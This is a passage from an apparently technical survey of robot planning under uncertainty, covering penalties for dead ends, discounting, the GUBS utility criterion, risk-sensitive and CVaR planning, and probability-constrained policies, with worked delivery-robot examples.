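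Roche and colleagues call this a failure-seeking bias and attribute it to the finite-penalty model. But in their example, the robot can give up only in dead ends. In the version by Kolobov and colleagues, it could give up at the start at a cost of 10, which is less than either 19 or 20. If D were above 20, every failed run would cost more than the safe policy from the penalty alone, and the successful risky runs would still cost 25. So if the robot can give up anywhere in this example, the planner never chooses the risky policy and instead either takes the safe route or stays at home.

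Staying at home is also sensible if D = 10 accurately reflects how bad a missed delivery is for the user, since preventing one would add 20 to the cost. A low penalty becomes a problem when the robot must set out anyway and keeps accumulating costs until it arrives or gets stuck, because it can then lower its total cost by getting stuck. Roche and colleagues propose counting costs only in successful runs and letting the user set a minimum goal probability, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the chance of failure.

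### Prices hidden in the model

Some planners put a price on failure without asking the user for one. A common way to keep costs finite is discounting, in which the planner multiplies a cost paid after *t* steps by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If every step in a dead end costs α, the total is

$$\alpha+\alpha\gamma+\alpha\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

With a cost of 1 per step, the cost of a dead end is therefore 20 if γ is 0.95, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. A user who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the planner look further ahead also multiplies the cost of failure by ten.

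Discounting also favours early arrival over certain arrival. If every step costs 1, including those in dead ends, a run that reaches the goal after *k* steps has a discounted cost of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). Minimising the expected cost is then the same as maximising the average of γ^k, with failed runs counted as 0. Suppose one route reaches the goal in 2 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a dead end, while another always reaches it in 10 steps. With γ = 0.95, the short route scores 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.81 and the certain route scores 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the planner chooses the short route. It would choose the certain route only if γ were above about 0.987.

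Teichteil-Königsbuch criticised discounting on these grounds. In his tests, planners that used it needed a γ above 0.95 to find the safest and lowest-cost policies for Triangle Tireworld, but only above 0.3 for exploding blocks. He pointed out that the user can't know the required value in advance. In another version of his grid world, the planners did not achieve the highest goal probability even with values above 0.99.

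The costs of failure in that grid explain why. Doors could close for good, and each move cost 1. After a door closed, every later move cost an extra 3 on the safer, more direct route and an extra 1 on the other. A robot stuck after one closure therefore incurred a total cost of 4/(1 − γ) on the safer route and 2/(1 − γ) on the other. Raising γ increases both totals, but the first remains twice the second. However close γ is to 1, a planner that minimises this total will accept a less safe route if the cost of failure there is low enough.

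A similar penalty can arise when the model penalizes every visit to a bad state instead of penalizing it once. Suppose the user wants to penalize broken glass by 20 but attaches the penalty to every state in which the glass is broken. If the robot has three steps left when the glass breaks, the penalties total 60. In the four-route example, this would change the planner's choice from Direct to Corridor. The robot would also have an incentive to break the glass as late as possible, since a breakage on the last step adds only 20. In a dead end, the penalties would never stop, and with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 per step would add up to 1,000.

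To apply the penalty only once, the planner can attach it to the step on which the glass first breaks, or add a fact that records the breakage, as Ceriani and Gerevini did for preferences. Applying the penalty at every step is right if the harm grows with time, as when a noisy robot stands outside a bedroom. The model has to match the kind of harm, because otherwise the same number can produce very different total penalties.

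### Learning with a finite penalty

A planner can compute these expected costs only if it has the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program has to learn by trial and error instead. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the cost of each action in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the cost of that action plus the lowest estimate in the next state. In a dead end with positive costs, the estimates keep rising, as they do in value iteration. Discounting stops the rise but introduces the hidden price on failure.

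Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, use a finite penalty for this purpose. They test two new algorithms, Finite-Penalty Q-learning and Dual Dyna-Q, on grid navigation and on planning problems written in a probabilistic version of PDDL. They report that both algorithms reliably reach the goal at low cost, and that they do significantly better than standard and discounted methods when there are dead ends. Polar, Delgado and Freire write in *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals* that few researchers had studied the trade-off between cost and goal probability in reinforcement learning.

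The penalty solves only part of the learner's problem. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proposed capping each state's cost in this way, provided that the learner can be reset whenever it gets stuck, which is easy in a simulator. A planner with a model can consider a fall down the stairs without damage, but a real robot that learns only from its own experience may have to fall before it can estimate the cost.

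### Choosing the number

Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose D, though they found it easy to guess by inspecting the problem. They could use any sufficiently large number, because they wanted the same policies as with an infinite penalty. A user who wants a compromise can also guess too high. Roche and colleagues asked for a goal probability of only 0.15 on one Triangle Tireworld problem, but the planner returned a policy that reached the goal with probability of about 0.94 when D = 50, and one that always succeeded when D = 100.

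Computing the break-even prices first can make it easier to choose a price. In the four-route example, the user doesn't have to decide whether a breakage is worth 50 or 150, because Corridor is best at either price. Small errors near a break-even price do little harm. If the right price is 30 and the user guesses 20, the planner takes Direct, which scores 87 at the right price, compared with 88.5 for Corridor. But if the right price is 200, the same guess still leads to Direct, which then scores 36, compared with 80 for Corridor.

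Designers can also translate the penalty into a risk and ask people whether they would accept it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend this as one of eight checks for reward functions, which supply the numbers that guide a learning program. The designer finds the point at which a safe option and a risky one score equally. With D = 100, for example, a saving of 5 units offsets an extra 5% chance of breaking glass. If a unit is a minute, the user can ask the owner of the glass whether saving five minutes is worth that extra risk. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found that most, and often all, of the reward functions they tested failed the first three checks, which include this one.

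They also discuss using money as the unit. Money suits glass and fuel, which have market prices, better than injuries. It also leaves open whose valuation counts, since the person who saves five minutes may not be the one who owns the glass. For driving, they list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among those with a stake.

The designer must also decide which events to penalize. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) object in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that driving programs have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions, which leaves out the risk that builds up beforehand. A planner with an accurate model already accounts for that risk. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 and an action has a 10% chance of causing one, the planner adds 100 to the action's expected penalty. A learner that has seen few crashes can't make this calculation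 reliably, so an extra penalty for risky behaviour may help it. But such a penalty can also distort the choice of policy. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded or penalized behaviour in this way. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.

A designer whose guess turns out badly will naturally watch the robot and adjust the number until it behaves as intended, but Knox and colleagues warn that this has consequences nobody has examined. Suppose a designer starts with D = 20 for broken glass, sees the robot take Direct and break things, and raises D to 25. The robot switches to Corridor and has a 36% chance of breaking nothing in 20 test runs, so the designer may well conclude that 25 is right.

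The robot then moves to a building where the corridor route costs 15 instead of 5. Corridor's net value is now 80, and the value of D at which Corridor and Direct are equally good rises from 24 to 16/0.25 = 64. With D still at 25, the robot goes back to Direct and breaks something in 30% of its runs. If the owner had set D to 150 from the start, the robot would have taken Corridor in the first building and Outside in the second.

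## Expected utility and attitudes to risk

A penalty that suits one building can be wrong for the next. Decision theory offers a more general approach. A utility function assigns a number to every way a run could turn out, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Fixed penalties are a simple case in which a unit of cost always counts the same. Other utility functions can put reaching the goal ahead of reducing cost in every building, or make a rare disaster count for more than it would in an average of costs.

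### From goals to utilities

Feldman and Sproull suggested combining decision theory with planning in the 1970s, but planning researchers did not take up the idea until the late 1980s, according to *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 2013). The idea was attractive because a goal only divides outcomes into successes and failures, so it can't represent that delivering two parcels out of three is better than delivering none. Pimentel and Brem therefore replaced the goal in STRIPS with a value for every state. In their test problem, a robot stacks blocks, and a state's value is the sum of each block's worth multiplied by its height. Haddawy and Hanks kept goals but graded them. A plan could earn part of a goal's value by achieving it late or incompletely, and a separate term covered the resources the plan used.

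Wellman and Doyle asked what can be inferred about a user's preferences from a goal. According to *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017), their answer is that the user prefers a run that reaches the goal to one of equal cost that does not. This leaves open whether delivering a parcel at a cost of 150 is better than abandoning it at a cost of 2. If reaching the goal is worth 100, as in the four-route example, delivering the parcel scores −50 and abandoning it scores −2, so abandoning it is better.

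Freire and Delgado wanted a stronger rule, under which any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, whatever their costs, and the better of two successful runs is the one with the lower cost. Assigning a fixed value to reaching the goal can't guarantee this, because a run's cost could always exceed that value.

### When values can be added

The simplest utility function adds up separate values. Poole (2013), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, gives the example of a robot that has to get into a laboratory and may fall down some stairs. Its utility is a prize plus what remains of its initial 200 units of resources. The prize is 1,000 for getting in, −1,000 for a crash and 0 otherwise. One path to the laboratory door uses 50 units and passes the stairs, while another uses 70 and avoids them. If the robot is otherwise sure to get in, a crash lowers the prize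 by 2,000. The path by the stairs saves 20 units, so it is better only if its crash probability is below 20/2,000, or 1%.

Adding the values of events is justified if the user cares how likely each event is but not which events occur together. A user can check this by imagining two coin tosses. With the first coin, heads means the parcel arrives and the glass breaks, and tails means neither happens. With the second coin, heads means only the parcel arrives, and tails means only the glass breaks. Each event has a probability of one half with either coin, so a user whose values can be added must be indifferent between the coins.

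Some users would not be. Suppose the robot carries medicine that will save a patient's life, which is worth 1,000. Broken glass counts as a loss of 40 if the patient dies but only 10 if the patient lives, because the owner then minds less. If *g* is 1 when the medicine arrives and *d* is 1 when glass breaks, and both are otherwise 0, then

$$U=1000\,g-40\,d+30\,g\,d$$

Two policies might both deliver the medicine in 80% of runs and break glass in 20%. One breaks glass only in runs that save the patient, for an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The other breaks it only in runs where the medicine never arrives, for an average loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. A planner that added a fixed penalty for glass would give both policies the same score. To tell them apart, it must keep track of the breakage until the end of the run. Similarly, Poole notes that when a robot earns interest on its running total, that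 total has to be part of the state.

Adding the two values already accounts for a life outweighing a glass, since 1,000 − 40 is far above 0. The user needs the extra term only if the breakage itself matters less once the patient is safe. An owner who has to buy a new glass either way may reasonably say that it matters just as much.

### Making every arrival better than every failure

Freire and Delgado call their model GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. The utility of a run with total cost C is

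$$U=\begin{cases}u(C)+K & \text{if the run reaches the goal}\\ u(C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

K is the value of the goal, and u is a function that turns cost into utility. Three conditions ensure that any successful run beats any failed one, and that a cheaper success beats a dearer one:

- u(C) always stays between two fixed limits, U_min and U_max.
- u(C) falls whenever the cost rises.
- K is greater than U_max − U_min.

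This is because the worst successful run scores at least U_min + K. The third condition ensures that this is more than U_max, the best score a failed run could have.

In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which is 1 at a cost of 0, about 0.37 at a cost of 10 and less than 0.01 at a cost of 50. This function stays between 0 and 1 however high the cost, so any K above 1 puts the goal first in every building.

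Such a K may give the goal more priority than the user wants, since delivering a parcel at a cost of a million then counts as better than abandoning it at a cost of 2. A user who disagrees can choose a smaller K, but then loses the guarantee.

### How much goal probability the planner may give up

The three conditions rank single runs. A policy produces a mixture of runs, so a policy with a lower goal probability can still win if it saves enough cost. Freire and Delgado proved a limit on this. Suppose policy A has a higher goal probability than policy B. The planner can prefer B only if

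$$\frac{P_B}{P_A}>\frac{K}{K+U_{max}-U_{min}}$$

The inequality comes from the case where costs favour B most. In that case, every run of A has such a high cost that its u is at the lower limit, so A scores U_min + K × P_A. B's successful runs have zero cost, while its failed runs accumulate cost forever, which brings their u to the lower limit. B therefore scores U_min + P_B × (U_max − U_min + K). Setting B's score above A's gives the inequality.

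If u ranges over an interval of length 1 and K is 9, the right-hand side is 9/10, so B can be preferred only if its goal probability is more than 90% of A's. With K = 1, it must be more than half of A's. With K above 89, a goal probability of 0.90 is preferred to one of 0.89 regardless of cost. Passing the test is not sufficient for B to be preferred, because B must also save enough cost.

The limit depends on the assumption that failed runs accumulate cost forever. Roche and colleagues note that failed runs still contribute to a policy's score under GUBS, and a robot that stops accumulating cost when its battery dies may have a high u when it fails. Suppose K is 9, A has a goal probability of 0.9 and B one of 0.8. If A has an extremely high cost and B has almost none even when it fails, A scores about 8.1 and B about 1 + 7.2 = 8.2. B scores higher with only 89% of A's goal probability. For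 robots like this one, the same reasoning limits the difference in goal probability instead of the ratio. For B to score higher, P_A − P_B must be less than (U_max − U_min)/K, or about 0.11 here.

GUBS avoids the mistake in the earlier example from Roche and colleagues, where a penalty of 10 made a policy that fails in 60% of runs look better than one that always reaches the goal. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 1, the policy that always succeeds scores 1.14 and the risky one scores 0.80, even if runs add no further cost once they fail.

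Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023), in *GUBS criterion*, generalised the limit on the ratio to a property that any planning criterion can have. A criterion has α-strong priority if, in every problem, it prefers a policy only when that policy keeps at least a share α of the alternative's goal probability. Their *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* illustrates this with a traveller who is at home at 11 in the morning and must reach the airport by 11 at night. Leaving at once succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving two hours later succeeds with probability 0.998, and staying at home never succeeds. Under strict priority for success, the traveller would always leave at once. GUBS with α = 0.998 allows either departure but rules out staying at home. If u has a range of 1, the user gets this α by setting K to α/(1 − α) = 499.

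A finite penalty or a discount factor guarantees only α = 0, which rules out nothing. In *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, Crispino (2023) found that GUBS was the only criterion in his comparison that could both accept a tiny loss of goal probability for a huge saving and guarantee any chosen α without knowledge of the problem. The airport paper adds α-MCMP, which can also guarantee any α.

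### Why the cost already spent matters

Under GUBS, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far as well as the current state, whereas in an ordinary SSP it depends only on the state. Suppose a robot comes to a junction where the quick road has a cost of 2 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9, while the safe road has a cost of 20 and always reaches it. Let u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 1, and suppose that a failed run accumulates cost forever, so that its utility is 0.

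| Already spent | Quick road | Safe road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × (0.819 + 1) = 1.64 | 0.135 + 1 = 1.14 |
| 30 | 0.9 × (0.041 + 1) = 0.94 | 0.007 + 1 = 1.01 |

A robot that has spent nothing takes the quick road, because the safe one would use up most of the utility it can still save. After spending 30 units, it takes the safe road. It has already lost nearly all of that utility, so another 20 units hardly matter, but the goal is still worth 1. Its choice changes at about 17.9 units.

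Letting past costs affect the decision may look like the sunk-cost fallacy. If u were linear, those costs would lower both scores equally and cancel out. But a linear u has no lower bound, so a user who wants one must give up the guarantee that reaching the goal always scores higher than failing.

The dependence on past cost makes policies hard to store, since the robot needs an instruction for every combination of state and amount spent, and there may be infinitely many amounts. Freire and colleagues solved this in 2019 for exponential functions, u(C) = e^(λC) with λ below 0. If the robot follows a fixed policy from state *s* after spending C, its expected utility is

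$$V(s,C)=e^{\lambda C}\,V_\lambda(s)+K\,P(s)$$

V_λ(s) is the expected exponential utility of the costs still to come, and P(s) is the goal probability. As the amount spent, C, grows, the first term shrinks towards 0 and the second stays the same. Past some amount C_max, no saving can make up for a lower goal probability. The best policy then maximizes the goal probability and uses cost only to break ties, so it no longer depends on C.

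To find C_max, the planner considers each action that would improve the exponential utility of this final policy but lower its goal probability. The action stops being worthwhile at

$$C=\frac{1}{|\lambda|}\ln\frac{\text{gain in exponential utility}}{K\times\text{loss of goal probability}}$$

C_max is the largest of these amounts. At the junction, the quick road gains 0.60 and loses 0.1, which gives 10 × ln 6.0 = 17.9. If costs are whole numbers, the planner can find the exact optimum by working backwards from C_max to 0, choosing the best action in every state at each level of accumulated cost. A larger K or a more dangerous shortcut lowers C_max. Such a shortcut is worth taking only while the robot's accumulated cost is low.

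### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a robot that has to cross a river. It can swim from any point on the bank, but the current may carry it down to a waterfall, which is a dead end. It can also walk to a distant bridge and cross safely, at a total cost of 201. MAXPROB always chooses the bridge. With K = 1, GUBS kept the goal probability above 0.96 for all three strengths of current they tried, although the theorem guaranteed only 0.5.

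In the 2019 experiments, Freire and colleagues added a 1% chance of falling into the river while walking along the bank, so no policy was certain to succeed. They compared exponential GUBS (λ = −0.1, K = 1) with a planner that prioritized success.

| Distance to the bridge | Planner | Goal probability | Average cost of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Success first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 | Exponential GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
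| 100 | Success first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | Exponential GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

With the more distant bridge, GUBS cut the cost by about a third and lost 0.2 percentage points of goal probability. An exact policy needs C_max instructions for each state: 44 for the nearer bridge and 123 for the farther one. When the researchers let the policy change at only five levels of accumulated cost, chosen one at a time by a greedy search, the result was very close to the optimum.

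Later work made the computation faster in some cases. Crispino developed eGUBS-AO*, which uses heuristic search to find exact solutions. His results indicate that it can outperform the simpler backward method when a good heuristic is available or the problem has very many states, but the backward method may do better elsewhere. The airport paper proposes UCT-GUBS, which simulates possible futures from the current state and picks one action at a time. It doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but the robot can start moving before the planner has worked out a complete policy.

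### Asking for a goal probability

Few users could say whether K should be 9 or 90, but many could say that 90% of deliveries must arrive. The theorem already connects the two. Let P* be the highest achievable goal probability and *p* the one the user asks for. If failed runs pay forever, the best GUBS policy has a goal probability of at least *p* whenever

$$K\geq\frac{p\,(U_{max}-U_{min})}{P^*-p}$$

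With P* = 0.95, *p* = 0.90 and a range of 1, a K of 18 is enough. With *p* = 0.94, the user needs a K of 94, and the required K grows without limit as *p* approaches P*.

*Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula for a goal reward high enough to guarantee that the best policy meets the requested goal probability. The planner can then maximise expected utility without a separate constraint. Roche and colleagues designed the method as a tractable approximation to the harder problem of minimising conditional cost subject to a minimum goal probability.

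They tested it on two standard problems, Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld, against two planners that accept explicit constraints. Its expected cost was significantly lower than that of i-dual, which put success first. It also avoided the bias towards failure that they attribute to the other planner, Chance-Constrained, in which giving up adds no cost. But a sufficient reward may be larger than necessary, so the robot may act more safely, and at a higher cost, than the user asked.

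### Equal averages, unequal risks

The shape of a utility function also determines the planner's attitude to risk. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, compare a 50% chance of $10 million with a certain $4.5 million. The gamble is worth $5 million on average, but many people would take the certain sum. Liu and Koenig model such a person with the utility −0.9999997^w, where *w* is the amount won. The gamble has an expected utility of −0.525 and the certain sum −0.260, so this person prefers the certain sum. They would value the gamble the same as receiving about $2.1 million for certain.

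The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose a steady plan always costs 20, while a risky one costs 10 in 99% of runs and 1,010 in the other 1%. The risky plan's expected cost is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,010 = 20, so a risk-neutral planner, which looks only at the average, is indifferent. A risk-averse planner can use the utility −e^(θC) with θ above 0, which makes each further unit of cost worse than the one before. To compare the plans in ordinary units, convert each expected utility back into the certain cost that would be equally bad:

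$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]$$

| Attitude | Steady plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-averse, θ = 0.001 | 20 | 27 |
| Risk-averse, θ = 0.005 | 20 | 191 |
| Risk-averse, θ = 0.01 | 20 | 550 |

The planner chooses the steady plan for any positive θ. The sure loss it would accept to avoid the disaster rises steeply with θ. At θ = 0.01, it would accept a sure loss of 549 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,010.

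Pimentel and Brem let the user set the planner's attitude to risk with a robustness factor R. They rescale the value V of each final state to lie between 0 and 1 and use V^(1−R) as its utility. At R = 0 the planner is risk-neutral, and higher values make it more cautious. They tested R = 0.5 and R = 0.6 on the block-stacking robot, whose attempts to lift or stack a block fail 28% of the time. The bolder plan builds a tower for the most valuable blocks before moving them, and can reach a value of 51 if all six actions succeed. The more cautious plan moves the most valuable block at once and can reach only 43. In 10,000 simulated runs, the cautious plan had a slightly lower average value (31.50 compared with 32.06), but its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 6.82 against 9.67.

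The exponential function in GUBS has the opposite effect. The curve e^(−0.1C) flattens as costs rise, so costs of 100 and 1,000 have almost the same value. If both plans always reach the goal, the risky one is equivalent to a certain cost of 10.1 and therefore ranks above the steady plan, which costs 20. Freire and Delgado described this function as risk-averse, but the 2019 paper calls it risk-prone, which is correct by the usual definition.

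A different function wouldn't entirely solve the problem. A planner is risk-averse at every level of cost only if u falls at least as steeply at high costs as at low ones, and such a function eventually drops below any limit. GUBS needs u to stay above some limit to guarantee that the goal comes first. If costs have no upper bound, a user therefore can't have both this guarantee and aversion to cost risk at every level. A robot with a fixed budget avoids the conflict, because u only has to fall in this way up to the budget.

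### The worst few runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the danger of disaster more directly. It is the average cost of the worst share *q* of runs, where the user chooses *q*. For the risky plan and *q* = 5%, the worst runs consist of the 1% that cost 1,010 and another 4% that cost 10. Their average is (0.01 × 1,010 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 210, compared with 20 for the steady plan. At *q* = 1% the risky plan's figure is 1,010, and at *q* = 100% CVaR is the ordinary expected cost. In general,

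$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_z\left[z+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\right]$$

At the best *z*, the average includes only the part of each run's cost above *z*. Whether a further cost counts depends on how close the run's total cost already is to *z*, so the best action can again depend on the cost so far.

A share of runs is easier to interpret than θ, but CVaR can hide differences that matter to the user. This happens in the four-route example when the penalty for broken glass is 100, failed deliveries are ignored and *q* is 5%. Direct breaks glass in 30% of runs and Corridor in exactly 5%, so the worst 5% of runs on each route all include a breakage. Those runs cost 102 on Direct and 105 on Corridor, which makes Corridor slightly worse by this measure even though it breaks glass one-sixth as often. Yard's figure is 50 and Outside's is 12, so the planner chooses Outside.

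### When expected utility is infinite

A risk-averse planner's expected utility can be minus infinity even without dead ends. Consider again a door that opens with probability 1/2 on each push, where each push costs 1. The total cost, C, averages 2. Suppose the utility is −2^C, one of the functions that Liu and Koenig use in an equivalent example. A run that needs *t* pushes has probability 1/2^t and utility −2^t, so it contributes −1 to the expected utility. Since *t* can be any positive whole number, these contributions add up to minus infinity. If another way of pushing works equally often but costs 2 each time, its expected utility is also minus infinity. The planner therefore can't rank the two by expected utility, though the second costs twice as much for the same number of pushes. With −e^(θC), the expected utility of the one-unit pushes is finite only if θ is below ln 2, about 0.69.

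Liu and Koenig give conditions under which expected utilities exist and are finite. If a model contains only costs, expected utilities always exist, though they may be infinite. A risk-seeking exponential utility function always gives a finite optimum. A risk-averse one does so if at least one policy has a finite expected utility from every state. A dead end where costs accumulate forever violates that condition, so the user has to cap the cost of failure. CVaR also requires a cap, because it is infinite if any run with infinite cost has a positive probability. A bounded utility function like the one in GUBS can't produce an infinite value.

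Models that mix costs and rewards can also leave expected utility undefined. If a robot alternately gains 1 and loses 1 forever, its total keeps switching between 1 and 0, so it has no long-run expected utility. Liu and Koenig proved that expected utilities exist for several kinds of utility function if the policy depends only on the current state and, for every policy and starting state, either the expected total gains or the expected total losses are finite. Some of these functions require stronger conditions. They conjectured that most of these results also hold for other policies. Discounting would keep the totals finite, but with exponential utility it can make every optimal policy depend on time.

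### Adding damage to the utility

GUBS puts a value on cost and on reaching the goal. It has no term for passable side-effect states, so it chooses Direct in the four-route example whatever K is. The user needs to subtract a further amount, L, from every run that breaks glass. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 9, the scores are

| Route | u(cost) | 9 × goal probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
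| Direct | 0.82 | 8.82 | 9.64 − 0.30L |
| Corridor | 0.61 | 8.55 | 9.16 − 0.05L |
| Yard | 0.37 | 8.10 | 8.47 − 0.02L |
| Outside | 0.30 | 8.10 | 8.40 |

The planner chooses Direct if L is below about 1.9, Corridor if L is between 1.9 and 15.1, and Outside if L is higher. As with a fixed penalty, it never chooses Yard.

L also affects the ranking of single runs. If L is below 8, any run that delivers the parcel beats any run that doesn't, even if the successful run breaks glass and the failed one doesn't. If L is above 10, any run that breaks nothing beats any run that breaks glass, even if only the run that breaks glass delivers the parcel. Between 8 and 10, neither rule holds in general. But these rules don't determine which policy the planner chooses. With L = 12, it still prefers Corridor to Outside, which never breaks anything, because a 5% chance of damage lowers Corridor's score by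 only 0.6.

These limits assume that L applies at most once per run. If the robot lost L for every glass it broke, a run with enough broken glasses could lose more than K, and a failed run could again have higher utility than a successful one. The user could prevent this by making the total loss a bounded function of the number of broken glasses, but the hundredth glass would then add almost nothing to the loss.

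## Setting a limit on risk instead of a price

A hospital may not know what penalty to assign to a broken glass, but still know that it will accept breakages in at most one delivery out of ten. It can set this limit as a risk cap, which is an upper limit on the probability of entering states of a given kind, and the planner looks for the best policy within it. A user can also limit failure by setting a minimum probability of reaching the goal.

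### Plans that are safe enough

*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) borrowed the idea of a limit on risk from engineers who build risky systems. They often can't or won't assign a utility to every outcome, so they instead require the probability of failure over some period of use to stay below a small number, ε. An ε-safe planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Goldman and Boddy agreed that maximising expected utility was the right approach in principle, but thought much work remained before planners could use it.

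The plan branches wherever an action has several possible outcomes. The planner multiplies the outcome probabilities along each branch and adds the results for the branches that reach the goal. It then works on the most probable unfinished branch and can stop once the total reaches 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, two finished branches with probabilities 0.80 and 0.16 are enough, so the robot has no instructions for the other 4% of runs.

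Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong result if the outcomes have a common cause. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can drive to either of two resorts, each on its own road. A blizzard has probability 0.1. A road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so each road is blocked with probability 0.0909. A planner that treats the roads as independent calculates the chance that both are blocked as 0.0909², or 0.008, and accepts the plan of trying one road and then the other. But a blizzard usually blocks both roads, so the true probability is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.001² = 0.081, which is too high for ε = 0.05. Goldman and Boddy therefore also outlined planners that build a model of such dependencies alongside the plan. In that model, if the first road is closed, the second probably is too, so a wealthy skier might do better to fly to Switzerland.

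AtLeastProb is Steinmetz and colleagues' name for the task of finding a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least θ, or proving that none exists. The planner keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the best achievable probability, and stops as soon as the lower one reaches θ or the upper one falls below it. For the locked door described earlier, the first two lower estimates were 0.5 and 0.65, and the first two upper estimates were 0.8 and 0.74. If θ is 0.6, the planner can accept a policy after the second lower estimate. If θ is 0.75, it can report after the second upper estimate that no policy is good enough. Stopping early improved coverage, the share of problems solved, by 8% with θ = 0.2 and 7% with θ = 0.9.

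Sometimes the user needs only a yes or no answer. A security tester, for example, may want to know whether an attacker's probability of reaching a server with customer data could exceed 0.01. But AtLeastProb does not rank the acceptable policies. With θ = 0.9, all four of the delivery robot's routes qualify, so the planner may return Outside, which has six times the cost of Direct.

### Counting expected visits

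In a constrained SSP, the planner minimises one cost, such as time, while keeping the expected totals of other costs, such as fuel or damage, within limits that the user sets. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a rescue drone that should miss as few targets as possible, with limits on its flight time, battery use and probability of visiting dangerous areas.

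The standard method doesn't compute the expected cost of each state. Its unknowns are the numbers x(s, a), which give the expected number of times that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. If every run can reach the goal, the problem is

$$\min_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_j(s,a)\le u_j \;\text{ for each limited cost } j$$

where C is the cost to minimise, C_j is a limited cost and u_j is its limit. The x values can't be negative, and they must also be consistent with the way the robot moves. For every state *s* outside the goal,

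$$\sum_{a} x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=s_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot must leave each state except a goal as often as it arrives there, and its start in s₀ counts as one arrival. This is like water in a network of pipes, where one unit flows in at the start and all of it must flow out at the goals. Suppose the robot pushes the door that opens on half of all pushes an average of *x* times. It then arrives at the closed door once at the start and *x*/2 times after failed pushes, so *x* = 1 + *x*/2, which gives *x* = 2, the average found earlier.

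All these conditions are linear in *x*, so the planner can pass them to standard linear programming software. In every state the robot visits, the policy takes action *a* with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the x values for that state. A limit on another cost adds only one more condition. An approach based on the Bellman equation would need a separate set of expected costs for each limit, all belonging to the same policy, and would have to multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown costs. This makes all but the smallest problems intractable.

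Flow that enters a dead end also needs a way out, so Trevizan and colleagues add an outlet there with a penalty, which they set to 1,000 in their experiments. The total flow through these outlets is the probability of failure. They also describe a version without penalties that puts reaching the goal first, subject to the same limits.

These limits apply to averages, so a single run may exceed them. A limit on every run is often impossible to satisfy. For example, the door needs more than ten pushes in one run out of 1,024, so no policy can guarantee that it opens within ten.

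A linear programme for the full problem has variables for every state the robot could reach. The i-dual algorithm of Trevizan and colleagues starts with only the initial state and extends the problem step by step:

1. Treat the unexplored states at the edge of the current problem as temporary goals, and charge an optimistic estimate of each remaining cost for stopping there.
2. Solve the linear programme for this smaller problem.
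3. Add the successors of every temporary goal that the resulting policy reaches.
4. Repeat until the policy reaches no temporary goals.

Because the estimates are never too high, the final policy is optimal for the full problem. In one domain, blocks could explode, and the planner had to limit the expected number of explosions while minimising the cost of its actions. On the first problem in this domain, i-dual explored about 3,500 states and took 10 seconds, while the full linear programme used 343,000 states and took 849 seconds. But the full programme was faster than the versions of i-dual that guaranteed an optimal policy on problems set in a building with one lift. Those problems had fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so leaving some out saved little time.

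### A cap on broken glass

The delivery robot chooses its route only once, so its linear programme has four variables, the probabilities of the four routes. Suppose the user caps the probability of damage at 0.10 and wants the highest net value. Direct breaks glass in 30% of runs, which exceeds the cap. The best single route within the cap is Corridor, with a damage probability of 0.05 and a net value of 90.

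Corridor leaves half of the allowance unused. If the robot takes Direct with probability 0.2 and Corridor with probability 0.8, the damage probability is

$$0.2\times 0.30+0.8\times 0.05=0.10$$

and the average net value is 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 90 = 91.2. No policy within the cap does better. The solution of a constrained SSP often has this form, whereas an ordinary SSP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state.

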